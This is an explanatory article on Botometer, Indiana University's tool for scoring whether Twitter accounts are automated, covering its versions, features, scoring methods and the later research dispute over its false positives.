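# Botometer: Indiana University's tool for detecting social bots

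## BotOrNot, 2014 to 2016: the first public bot detector for Twitter

Botometer is a tool that scores how closely a social media account resembles known automated accounts. A research group at Indiana University, now called the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), launched it in May 2014 as BotOrNot, a website for checking Twitter accounts. By 2020 the group had released three more full versions and a faster one, BotometerLite. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial by members of the team, lists these versions in order. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and the Twitter tool became Botometer X, an archive of old scores. In October 2026 the group announced Botometer Blue, a version for the smaller network Bluesky (OSoMe, *New OSoMe tools*, 2026).

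### Social bots, open data and the Truthy project

A social bot is an account that software controls at least in part. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2015), a survey by the team behind the tool, defines it more narrowly, as an algorithm that posts and interacts with people automatically while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". That definition fits deceptive accounts best, but many bots deceive nobody. The Irish Times illustrated its coverage of BotOrNot's launch with Stealth Mountain, an account that had corrected other users' misspellings of "sneak peek" more than 430,000 times. Other bots do harm, sometimes without being designed to. Ferrara and colleagues describe bots that retweeted false accusations after the Boston Marathon bombing, and a bot campaign that generated fake discussion of a company called Cynk. Trading algorithms reacted, and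 the company's market value rose 200-fold.

Researchers have no agreed test for which accounts count as bots. Many accounts mix human and automated activity, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced researchers cannot easily classify them. A classifier trained on labelled accounts therefore reflects the judgments of the people who labelled them.

Most research on bots concerns Twitter because Twitter let outside programs request public tweets and profiles through an API, an interface for getting data from another program. Filippo Menczer, one of the leaders of the Indiana group, told the trade outlet MeriTalk in 2016 that Facebook offered nothing comparable for individual accounts, which were mostly private.

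The group had been using Twitter's openness since 2010, when it built Truthy, a website that tracked political messages before that year's US midterm elections. The group was looking for astroturf, meaning campaigns that a single person or organisation runs but passes off as spontaneous grassroots support (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010, *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams*). Truthy collected a sample of 4 to 8 million tweets a day and tracked how hashtags, links, user names and phrases spread between accounts.

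It found a network of about ten bots smearing Chris Coons, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Delaware. The bots posted thousands of tweets with links to one website. They varied the hashtags and added junk characters to the links to make the duplicates look different. They also mentioned popular users, so that the same news would seem to reach those users from several people at once. Most of the accounts were traced to the person who ran the website.

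Truthy classified messages rather than accounts. Ratkiewicz and colleagues argued that spam filters based on account properties, such as the time between tweets, would miss astroturf because many of the people who spread a successful campaign are real users fooled by the first bots. BotOrNot did use account properties, but for the narrower task of estimating how much a given account looks like a bot.

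The US Department of Defense partly funded BotOrNot through a 2012 award to the team of just over $2 million for a project on detecting persuasion campaigns early, according to the university's announcement, excerpted in Price (2014), *Indiana University Computer Scientists Develop Tool for Uncovering Bot-Controlled Twitter Accounts*. Ferrara and colleagues call BotOrNot the first publicly available interface for detecting social bots on Twitter, and a year after its launch they still knew of no other.

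### From a screen name to a bot score

*BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes how the tool worked. A visitor signed in with a Twitter account and typed the screen name of the account they wanted to check. They had to sign in because BotOrNot made its requests to Twitter on their behalf, within Twitter's limit of 180 requests per 15 minutes. It fetched up to 200 of the account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets by others that mentioned the account. A server then calculated more than 1,000 numbers, called features, from this data, ran a classifier on them and sent back a score with explanatory charts. The cap on tweets shortened the wait, but *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that it also made the features noisier, because each was based on little data.

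The features fall into six classes. The examples below come from the list of 1,150 features that Varol and colleagues published. The counts come from a smaller version of the system, which Varol, Davis and colleagues presented in the poster *Bot-or-Not*.

| Class | Two examples | Features on the poster |
|---|---|---|
| User | Number of digits in the screen name; age of the account in days | 56 |
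| Friends | Follower counts of the account's contacts; share of contacts with a default profile and picture | 208 |
| Network | Density of the retweet network; clustering among hashtags that occur together | 101 |
| Temporal | Time between consecutive tweets; time between consecutive retweets | 16 |
| Content | Number of words in a tweet; frequency of verbs | 274 |
| Sentiment | Happiness score of the words in a tweet; number of positive emoticons | 226 |

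The label "friends" is slightly misleading. Twitter's limits ruled out detailed use of follower lists, so "friends" here are the accounts that retweeted or mentioned the account in question, and those that it retweeted or mentioned. Content and sentiment supply 500 of the poster's 881 features, so more than half of the features came from the text of tweets, and the language tools used to analyze that text were made for English.

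Many features summarize a longer list of values. An account with 200 tweets has 199 gaps between them and an account with 31 tweets has 30, but the classifier needs the same number of inputs for every account. The system therefore reduced each list to eight statistics: minimum, maximum, median, mean, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the values are), kurtosis (how much weight sits in extreme values) and entropy (how unpredictable the values are).

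In an invented example, two accounts post six tweets each. One belongs to a person who posts five tweets in a burst and the sixth after lunch, leaving gaps of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 90 minutes. The other is run by a scheduling program, which leaves gaps of 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 minutes.

| Statistic | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 19 |
| Maximum | 90 | 21 |
| Median | 2 | 20 |
| Mean | 20 | 20 |
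| Standard deviation | 35.0 | 0.6 |
| Skewness | 1.5 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Entropy (bits, each distinct gap as its own category) | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Both accounts average one tweet every 20 minutes, so the mean cannot separate them, but the standard deviation and the median easily can. Applying the same eight statistics to other measurements produces many more features. Parts of speech alone yield 144, because there are nine categories, each measured as both a frequency and a proportion, and eight statistics for each measure.

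These numbers went into a random forest, a classifier made up of many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on features (is the account less than 90 days old? is the standard deviation of its gaps below one minute?) that ends in a label, bot or human. During training, an algorithm chooses each test so that the two groups it produces are each as close as possible to all bots or all humans. Varol and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group in which a share *p* of the accounts are bots. The index is zero when the group is all bots or all humans, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two are equally common. Each of the forest's 100 trees was trained on a different random sample of accounts and features, which made it less likely that they would all make the same mistake.

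Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social Bots* that the bot score is the fraction of trees that label the account a bot. If 70 out of 100 trees do so, the score is 0.7. This means only that the account looks more like the bots in the training data than an account at 0.3 does. It does not mean there is a 70% chance that the account is automated.

The early website did little to stop users from reading the score as a probability, which they very commonly did. It displayed scores as percentages, and Davis and colleagues wrote of a "bot-likelihood score". The site also showed results from six further forests, each trained on a single class of features. These results could differ widely for the same account. In the sample screen that Davis and colleagues printed, one account scores 81% on user features and 40% on network features.

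### The honeypot data and the figure of 0.95

The first training data came from a Texas study, *Seven Months with the Devils* (2011), in which Lee, Eoff and Caverlee ran 60 Twitter accounts as honeypots, or bait, for seven months and collected about 36,000 candidate "content polluters". The bait accounts posted gibberish that no person would have a reason to follow, so any account that followed them was suspect. The human examples came from a random sample of Twitter accounts that were still active three months later and that Twitter had not suspended. This is a reasonable filter against spammers, but it is weaker than checking that a person ran each account.

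The Indiana team used these lists to assemble a dataset of about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans, with 5.6 million tweets by or about them. Davis and colleagues call the bots "manually verified", but critics later objected that a honeypot catches spammers, who are not necessarily bots.

To test the classifier the team used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the labelled accounts into ten parts, trained on nine, scored the tenth, and repeated the procedure until each part had served once as the test. No account was scored by a forest that had trained on it. The result was an AUC of 0.95. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human:

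AUC = P(score of a bot > score of a human), with ties counting half.

Guessing would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every bot outscores every human. Pairing each of the 15,000 bots with each of the 16,000 humans gives 240 million pairs, and at 0.95 the human outscores the bot in about 12 million of them.

AUC measures how well the detector ranks bots above humans, not the share of accounts it classifies correctly, although Ferrara and colleagues wrote of "detection accuracy above 95%". To sort accounts into bots and humans, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which an account counts as a bot. The number of mistakes depends on that threshold and on how common bots are among the accounts being checked. About half of the training accounts were bots, while some estimates at the time of the launch put fake accounts at one in ten on Twitter as a whole.

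Davis and colleagues warned that the figure probably overstated current performance because the training data were old. The honeypots had operated in 2009 and 2010, and bots had changed since then. Ferrara and colleagues describe newer bots that searched the web for material to fill their profiles, posted on a human daily rhythm and answered questions from other users. Cross-validation cannot reveal this problem, since the test accounts come from the same collection and the same years as the training accounts.

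Varol and colleagues later measured the loss in accuracy by taking the random forest trained on the honeypot data and testing it on accounts active in late 2015 that volunteers had labelled by hand. The AUC fell to 0.85, so the model ranked a human as more bot-like than a bot in about 15% of human-bot pairs, compared with 5% at an AUC of 0.95. This confirmed the earlier warning, and the team's next task was to retrain the model on newer accounts.

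The group had already run into the shortage of good examples in a contest held in early 2015 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Working with the University of Michigan, it found all 39 target bots in a replayed Twitter data set, made seven wrong guesses and came third of six teams. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) reports that the top three teams all found that machine learning was not enough on its own because there was too little training data.

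### Early use

BotOrNot began as only a website because the team lacked the capacity to run a public API. Helped by some press coverage, it handled about 18,000 queries in its first eight months. Its developers expected the public to use it to check individual accounts. Clayton Davis, the doctoral student who built the web interface, suggested in the Indiana Daily Student's *Tool exposes fake Twitter accounts* (2014) that it might also help to find fake reviews on shopping sites.

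While trying to fix occasional outages, the team noticed that certain IP addresses were sending far more requests than the rest, and it imposed rate limits. The service became more stable, and total use went up. The heaviest users had found the website's internal interface and were calling it from their own programs. After a period of more than 8,000 requests a day, the team decided to allow such access openly, and on 11 December 2015 it announced a public API with higher limits.

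Davis and colleagues report that the service answered more than 540,000 requests over the following month, or about 18,000 a day. The website had taken its first eight months to handle that many. Total requests since the launch passed one million, and the team had stored scores for more than 900,000 different accounts, which it planned to use to improve the classifier.

BotOrNot's API let researchers score every account in a data set without building a classifier. In May 2016 the Indiana group opened the Observatory on Social Media, a public collection of tools for studying Twitter that included BotOrNot. On 23 May, Menczer (2016) announced a combination of the Observatory's and BotOrNot's APIs to show how much of the conversation on a given topic bots were sustaining.

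## Retraining and redesign, 2017 to 2020

BotOrNot's training data kept going out of date. Bot makers changed their methods, partly to survive Twitter's purges. The labelled accounts also changed when their owners abandoned them, spammers took them over or Twitter suspended them. Twitter also altered the data it gave to outside programs, which forced the team to change the model's features. The team therefore replaced the model three times in six years. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates and contents of the first three versions.

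| Version | In service | Training data | Features | Cross-validated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 to May 2016 | Honeypot data | 1,150 | 0.95 |
| 2 | May 2016 to May 2018 | Honeypot data and newer hand-labelled accounts | 1,150 | 0.94 |
| 3 | May 2018 to September 2020 | Eight datasets | 1,209 | 0.97 |
| 4 | From September 2020 | Fourteen datasets, without the honeypot data | More than 1,000 | 0.99 |

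The team calculated each AUC in the last column on a different collection of accounts, so the column does not measure progress on a fixed test. The later collections also contain large groups of bots that are easy to recognise.

The tool's name and model changed at different times. Menczer still wrote of BotOrNot in May 2016, after version 2 had gone into service, and a paper the team posted in March 2017 still gave a web address ending in "botornot". The tool had become Botometer by 26 May 2017, when the team uploaded a Python package for calling its API. The package's page, PyPI's *botometer 1.0* (2017), describes the tool as "formerly BotOrNot", and a notice on the older package, PyPI's *botornot 0.3*, directs users to the new one. The team gave no reason for the new name on either page.

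### Version 2: labelling newer accounts by hand

Varol and colleagues needed newly labelled accounts to test the honeypot model on current bots. They monitored a stream of about 10% of public tweets for three months from October 2015. They kept accounts with English-language profiles that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 during those months, or about one a day. About 14 million accounts qualified.

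The team scored all 14 million accounts with the old model, divided the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands and drew 300 accounts from each, because a random sample would have contained few bots and few difficult cases. With the help of four volunteers, it then inspected the 3,000 profiles and marked each as human, bot or undecided. The annotators had seen examples of both kinds but had no precise rules, and they spent about 35 seconds on each account. After the team discarded the undecided cases, the published dataset contained 826 bots and 1,747 humans.

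Some accounts went to more than one annotator, and pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of them. Two people can also agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators agreed with one another on 75% of accounts. The κ statistic, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58% of accounts. Varol and colleagues called the agreement moderate but expressed high confidence in the labels. The annotators agreed slightly more often with the old classifier (79%, κ = 0.5) than with one another, so the labels were a rather uncertain standard for judging it.

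The old model had an AUC of 0.85 on the newer accounts. A model trained and tested on those accounts alone reached 0.89, and one trained and tested on both the newer accounts and the honeypot accounts reached 0.94. The rise from 0.85 to 0.94 overstates the improvement on newer bots, because the test that produced 0.94 included the honeypot accounts, which were easier to classify.

The newer bots were harder to detect. In a model trained on a mixture of the two datasets, scores clustered around 0.9 for honeypot bots, 0.6 for the newer bots, and 0.1 for humans in both datasets. At the most accurate threshold, the classifier flagged 15% of the accounts labelled human and missed 11% of those labelled bot. The accounts it wrongly flagged included people whose tweets came from other apps, unusually active users, and organisations whose accounts were run partly by staff and partly by software. It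 also tended to give high scores to people who tweeted in several languages, so the team added a second classifier that ignored language.

### The estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts were bots

Varol and colleagues used the same material to estimate how common bots were. They trained several models on different mixtures of old and new accounts. For each model, they chose the threshold that classified the most labelled accounts correctly, then counted how many of the 14 million accounts scored above it. The model trained only on honeypot data classified 9% of accounts as bots. Models trained only on the newer accounts classified up to 15% as bots, because they were more sensitive to bots that behaved like people. Models trained on both gave estimates in between.

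The range therefore reflects a choice of training data, not a statistical margin of error. Varol and colleagues considered even 15% conservative, since the most sophisticated bots might have fooled the annotators. But the method counts every account that scores above a threshold, so humans wrongly flagged as bots raise the estimate. Twitter's own estimate, in a 2014 filing to the US financial regulator, was 5% to 8.5% of its users.

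The two estimates also cover different populations. The Indiana figure applies only to English-language accounts that tweeted about once a day or more. Later descriptions often shortened this to "active Twitter accounts", as Yang and colleagues did when they described version 3 in 2019. That version also used the upper figure, 15%, to calculate one of its outputs.

### Version 3: new data and recalibrated scores

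The Observatory on Social Media's *Three new tools to study and counter online disinformation* announced an upgraded Botometer on 10 May 2018. The upgrade linked Botometer to Hoaxy, the group's search engine for tracing how stories from low-credibility sources spread on Twitter, so Hoaxy's users could see whether the accounts spreading a story looked automated.

The team trained version 3 on eight datasets. Besides the two older ones, these included spambots, a network of pornographic bots that advertised scam sites, fake followers that the team had bought from vendors, accounts that users had reported through the website, and celebrity accounts, which served as further human examples. The team published its training data in the Observatory on Social Media's *Bot Repository*, a collection of labelled datasets from several research groups. Other researchers could use it to train competing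 detectors or check the labels.

Yang and colleagues trained models on progressively larger collections to test what each addition contributed. Adding new kinds of bot did not make the classifier worse at recognising the old kinds. But accuracy was generally lower on datasets a model had not trained on, especially for bots. Adding the pornographic bots brought the largest gain, because earlier models had missed these accounts, which had realistic profiles and very few tweets.

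The new features were meant to detect accounts in political influence campaigns. One compared an account's time zone with those of its followers. A profile set to US Eastern time with followers mostly on Moscow time would look suspicious. Others looked for mass deletion of tweets. If an account's tweet total averages one a day over five years, but it has posted 500 a day for the past two days, it has probably been deleting tweets. Twitter later stopped providing time zone and language metadata, so the team had to drop the features that relied on it.

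Version 3 also changed how the website presented scores, because an explanation there had not stopped users from reading them as probabilities. The raw scores also bunched in the middle of the scale, which made most verdicts look uncertain. The team applied Platt scaling, which passes the raw score *s* through an S-shaped curve:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

A fitting procedure chooses *a* and *b* so that about 70% of the training accounts with a calibrated score near 0.7 are bots, and so on for other scores. The curve spreads the scores out but keeps the accounts in the same order, so the AUC does not change. The website then multiplied the calibrated score by five, so that 0.7 appeared as 3.5 and no longer resembled a percentage.

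In a survey of 731 visitors to the website in autumn 2018, over 80% found the scores easy to understand. Yang and colleagues cautioned that the respondents were self-selected and tended to be active users. The survey also did not test whether respondents understood the scores correctly.

### The Complete Automation Probability

Calibrated scores did not give the probability that an account was a bot, because roughly half of the training accounts were bots and most Twitter accounts are not. The rarer bots are, the larger the share of high-scoring accounts that belong to unusual humans. Version 3 therefore introduced the Complete Automation Probability (CAP), which uses Bayes' theorem to combine the score with an assumed share of bots, *p*. The team set *p* at 0.15, the upper end of its earlier estimate.

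At first CAP gave the probability for an account with exactly a given score. This required smooth curves for how often bots and humans receive each score. Several standard methods fitted badly, and the team settled on polynomials of degree 40. Version 4 changed CAP to a cumulative probability, covering all accounts with a score of *s* or higher:

P(bot | score ≥ *s*) = *p* · P(score ≥ *s* | bot) / [*p* · P(score ≥ *s* | bot) + (1 − *p*) · P(score ≥ *s* | human)]

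Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of bots and 1% of humans score at least *s*. With *p* = 0.15, a group of 10,000 accounts contains 1,500 bots and 8,500 humans. Of these, 900 bots and 85 humans score at least *s*, so CAP is 900/985, or 91%. For the same score, CAP would be 98% if half the accounts were bots and 55% if only 2% were. Yang and colleagues recognised that someone studying a suspicious group of accounts would need a higher *p*, but Botometer applied one value to everybody.

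The cumulative form suits a researcher who wants to classify every account above a threshold as a bot. It is less suited to judging one account, because the average includes accounts with higher scores. The probability that an account scoring exactly *s* is a bot is normally lower than its CAP.

Yang and colleagues also misname an error rate when they discuss CAP in *Botometer 101*. They take a raw score of 0.96 with a CAP of 90% and write that using it as a threshold means "a false positive rate of 10%". The 10% is the false discovery rate, the share of flagged accounts that are human. The false positive rate is the share of all human accounts that are flagged. In the invented example with *p* = 0.15, the false discovery rate is about 9% (85 of 985) and the false positive rate is 1% (85 of 8,500). A researcher who confused the two rates would misjudge how many real people a threshold removes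 from a study.

### Version 4: a separate classifier for each kind of bot

Retraining on new examples helped, but a single forest had to learn one boundary between humans and every kind of bot. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, investigated why this failed on unfamiliar bots. Using four datasets, they trained forests on one and tested them on another. Humans scored low in almost every test, but unfamiliar bots often did too. This reduced recall, the share of bots that a classifier catches, more than precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

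The cause was that different kinds of bots differ from human accounts in different ways. In one dataset, the most useful feature for detecting traditional spambots was how much their use of adjectives varied. For bots that posted about political candidates, it was a measure of sentiment, and for fake followers, it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers. A random forest trained on all of them together relies most on the features that separate the largest groups, so a few hundred examples of a new kind have little influence among tens of thousands of old ones.

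Version 4 replaced the single forest with an Ensemble of Specialized Classifiers (ESC). One general forest learns from all the bots and humans, much as version 3 did. Each of the others learns from one type of bot and an equal number of humans drawn from all the datasets. When a user requests a score, every forest scores the account. The system treats a high score from a specialist as evidence for that type of bot, and a low score from the general forest as evidence for a human. Writing *s*₀ for the general forest's score and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the specialists' scores, it finds the largest of

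1 − *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ

and returns the score of the forest that produced it. Suppose the general forest gives an account 0.35, the fake-follower forest 0.9 and all the others less than 0.3. The largest value is 0.9, against 0.65 for "human", so the account scores 0.9. If the general forest had given 0.05, the value for "human" would have been 0.95 and the account would have scored 0.05. This rule pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale.

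CNetS, the Indiana research centre that housed the project, listed six types of bot in its 2020 announcement, *Botometer V4*. Scores for these types replaced the old website's six scores for classes of features.

| Type | Examples in the training data |
|---|---|
| Astroturf | Political bots, and accounts that joined schemes to follow one another and systematically deleted posts |
| Fake follower | Accounts bought to inflate follower counts |
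| Financial | Bots that posted with cashtags, the stock-market equivalent of hashtags |
| Self-declared | Bots listed on the website botwiki.org |
| Spammer | Spambots from several datasets |
| Other | Bots found through manual labelling, user feedback and other means |

Version 4 also inferred an account's main language from a sample of its tweets. For non-English accounts, the website showed a language-independent score that left out features based on English text. The English and language-independent scores come from different classifiers, and *Botometer 101* warns researchers not to mix them in one analysis. Scores from different versions of Botometer are usually not comparable either.

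Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues measured the gain by comparing ESC with version 3 on six datasets kept out of training. They summarised precision and recall with the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

| Test | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six datasets | Version 3 | 52% | 42% | 47% |
| | ESC | 64% | 84% | 73% |
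| Combined test set | Version 3 | 70% | 77% | 73% |
| | ESC | 70% | 86% | 77% |

The paper's headline figure, a 56% improvement in F1, comes from an average that counts six datasets equally, including one with only 27 bots. Three of the six came from the critics Rauchfleisch and Kaiser and shared accounts with one another, and two of those three contained bots that were also in ESC's training data. ESC still beat version 3 on those two when the team removed the overlapping bots from training. The combined set counts each account once, so it gives a more cautious estimate. On it, ESC caught more bots with no loss of precision, but F1 rose by only four points.

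ESC was no better than version 3 on accounts like those it was trained on, with a cross-validated AUC of 0.96 against 0.97. The deployed version scored 0.99 after the team changed the training data. The team had examined accounts labelled human that version 3 scored low and ESC scored high, three quarters of which came from the honeypot study. In a random sample of 50, most of the labels were out of date because the accounts had been inactive for years, now posted spam or were controlled by other apps. The team removed the honeypot dataset and added accounts from the test sets to the training data. This probably improved the public tool, but those test sets could no longer provide an independent check on it.

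With ESC, the team could add a forest for a new kind of bot without retraining the others. In one trial, the team removed version 2's hand-labelled accounts from the training data, then used them as new examples. ESC needed fewer of them than version 3 to reach a given F1 score.

### BotometerLite: speed from less data

Botometer remained slow through these changes because it needed each account's recent tweets and mentions. Twitter's limits allowed a program to collect these for at most 43,200 accounts a day with one access key, so a study of several million accounts could take months. BotometerLite, which the team released alongside version 4, used only the profile information that Twitter supplied in bulk. This raised the limit to about 8.6 million accounts a day.

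Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) describe a bot detector with 20 features in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*. Eight features come directly from the profile, such as the number of followers and whether Twitter had verified the account. The other twelve are simple calculations, such as tweets per hour since the account's creation. One of these measures how random a screen name looks. The team counted how often each of the 3,969 possible pairs of characters occurred in over two million names, then scored each name by the geometric mean of its pairs' likelihoods. A random string scores low because it contains many rare pairs.

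With so few features, contradictions between datasets became a serious problem. Some models trained on one dataset had an AUC below 0.5 on another, meaning that they tended to score its humans as more bot-like than its bots. The team therefore trained a model on each of the 247 usable combinations of version 3's eight training datasets and ranked the models on six tests: cross-validated AUC, AUC on each of four datasets outside the training data, and agreement with Botometer's ranking of 100,000 random accounts. It then multiplied each model's six ranks together and chose the model with the smallest product. That model used five of the eight datasets and left out the honeypot accounts, the pornographic bots and the purchased followers.

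| AUC on | Botometer version 3 | BotometerLite, five datasets | Same method, all eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified accounts | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Hand-labelled accounts with varied follower counts | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Hand-labelled accounts that retweeted in Italian | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

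The model trained on five datasets beat the one trained on all eight in every row, so using less data clearly helped. But the first two rows make it look better than it is, because the team used those results to choose it. On the Italian accounts, it did not do much better than guessing and was clearly worse than the full Botometer. *Botometer 101* recommends version 4 whenever a study is small enough to use it.

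Price also limited the use of BotometerLite. It came only with a plan costing $50 a month, which included 200 requests a day, each covering up to 100 accounts. Each further 100 requests cost $1, so scoring 8.6 million accounts in a day would have cost about $860 on top of the subscription.

BotometerLite could also score an account from a saved tweet, even after Twitter had suspended the account. The model needed only the account's profile, and every tweet downloaded from Twitter included a copy of its author's profile at the time of collection. The team later used BotometerLite to produce the archived scores in Botometer X.

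## Wide use and the dispute over false positives, 2016 to 2022

By 2022 Botometer was handling about 250,000 queries a day, roughly fourteen times the daily number in the month after its API opened. It had handled more than half a billion since its launch, according to Yang and colleagues. A Google Scholar search for the tool's two names returned 918 results in July 2020 and 1,720 in May 2022. Many of the studies in those results chose a threshold score and counted every account above it as a bot, and this step drew most of the criticism.

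### Counting bots, removing them and reporting on them

Researchers often used the tool to measure how much of a debate came from bots. Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara, one of the tool's developers, did this for the 2016 US presidential election. *Measuring social spam and the effect of bots on information diffusion* (Ferrara, 2017) describes the method. Bessi and Ferrara collected 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million accounts. Twitter's limits kept them from scoring every account, so they scored the 50,000 most active, which had posted about 60% of the tweets. Of these accounts, 7,183 scored above 0.5. Scaling up to the whole collection, they estimated that about 400,000 accounts, or 15%, were bots and that these had posted 19% of the tweets.

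The scaling is doubtful because the 50,000 accounts were the busiest 2% rather than a random sample. If Ferrara is right that incessant posting is among the strongest signs of a bot, these accounts should include a larger share of bots than the rest.

Other researchers used the scores to separate bots from the people they wanted to study. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral did so for a 2018 article in *Science*, which concluded that false news spread faster than true news on Twitter because of people rather than bots. In this kind of study, a false positive removes a real person from the sample.

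The scores also reached the general public through an April 2018 report by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which said that automated accounts posted two-thirds of the tweets that linked to popular websites. According to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Pew counted accounts scoring above 0.43 as bots. Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger used a threshold of 0.76 when they estimated that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign, so an account scoring 0.6 would have counted as a bot in Pew's study but not in theirs.

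### Testing Botometer on politicians and self-declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 mainly on accounts that a person could easily classify. The human accounts belonged to members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bot accounts described themselves as bots. They also included the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand for version 2, and requested scores for all 4,134 usable accounts every day for three months in spring 2019.

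The AUC was 0.85 for the whole collection. It was 0.93 for distinguishing the mostly English-language bots from members of Congress, but only 0.77 for distinguishing the same bots from German politicians, even though the bot score was calculated without regard to language.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, the share that the Botometer team assumed for Twitter, and applied Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76. Only 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed 80% of the bots. When German politicians were the only humans in the sample, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer missed 90% of the bots.

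The false positive rate behind the first result was low, at 2.5%. In a population of 10,000 accounts, the threshold would flag 300 of the 1,500 bots and about 208 of the 8,500 humans, so humans would make up 41% of the flagged accounts.

The developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians the tool had flagged and found one whose Facebook posts went to Twitter automatically. Most of the others had not been tweeting.

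Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots in the main list had scores on both sides of 0.76, as did 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the members of Congress. A single crossing was enough to count, which makes this a strict test, but many published studies scored each account only once.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still recommended the tool as one step in an investigation that also included checking accounts by hand, and they acknowledged that version 4 performed better. Their own test was limited because bots that announce themselves may differ from bots built to deceive.

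### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) were much harsher in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, concluding that research based on Botometer had investigated little except the tool's own errors. When they tested the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018, 47% scored above 0.5, compared with 0.4% when they repeated the test in May 2019.

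Version 3 had replaced version 2 between the two tests, and its new examples of human accounts included celebrities. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that the team had also added the Congress accounts. The 47% therefore came from a model that the team retired a month later, and the 0.4% may be a poor guide to how the tool classifies people unlike those in the training data. The tool still flagged many accounts in other groups that Gallwitz and Kreil tested in May 2019, including 12% of Nobel laureates, 18% of Reuters journalists and 36% of staff at the German news agency dpa.

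*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023), co-written by two of Botometer's developers, Menczer and Kai-Cheng Yang, objects to such samples. It points out that teams with dedicated software often run prominent people's accounts, so these accounts are poor examples of ordinary human use. The objection is reasonable for the Congress test but weaker for the accounts of individual journalists.

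In May 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil also used Botometer to score 521,991 followers of German parties and found 51.8% above Keller and Klinger's threshold, five times the share reported for the 2017 campaign. They sorted the flagged accounts by score and inspected every 2,500th one, 109 in all, checking its tweets, their timing and the apps it used. They judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet received a score close to the maximum.

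For a second check, Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account from a list of 197,971 flagged accounts in Adam Dunn and colleagues' study of vaccine tweets. Of the 132 accounts sampled, eleven no longer existed. The pair judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be human, including a paediatrician, a trauma surgeon and several medical researchers. The other five were automated but harmless, such as a feed of science jobs. Gallwitz and Kreil also report the results of two other research teams that had checked accounts in their own studies.

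| Accounts | Checked by hand | Flagged among those checked | Automated among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweets, 2017 to 2019 | 121 | 121 | 5 |
| Debate about masks | 500 | 29 | 0 |
| Opinions on Covid-19 vaccines | 68 | 68 | 1 |

These checks are strong evidence that most flagged accounts in the four studies belonged to people. Gallwitz and Kreil went further and wrote that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties was zero, but a sample of 109 is too small to support that. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts had been bots, a sample of this size would still have contained none about one time in twenty, because 0.973¹⁰⁹ is about 0.05. The result is therefore compatible with about 7,300 bots among the 270,572 flagged accounts.

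They also did not check the 251,000 accounts that scored below the threshold. They assumed that Botometer was no worse than chance, so bots were no more common among these accounts than among those above the threshold. If so, the 2.7% limit applies to all the followers, and at most about 14,000 of them were bots.

Cresci and colleagues object to the German check, pointing out that Gallwitz and Kreil used different accounts and a different model from Keller and Klinger, and that version 3 had recalibrated its scores, so 0.76 in 2019 was not the same threshold as in 2017. This weakens the comparison between 9.9% and 51.8%. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged accounts, but this objection is weak because the precision of such an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population.

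Researchers also disagree about what counts as a bot. Cresci and colleagues count any partly automated account as a bot, which could include people who cross-post from Instagram or let a game tweet their scores. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight such accounts among the 109, so a broader definition would change the count but would not make the tool accurate.

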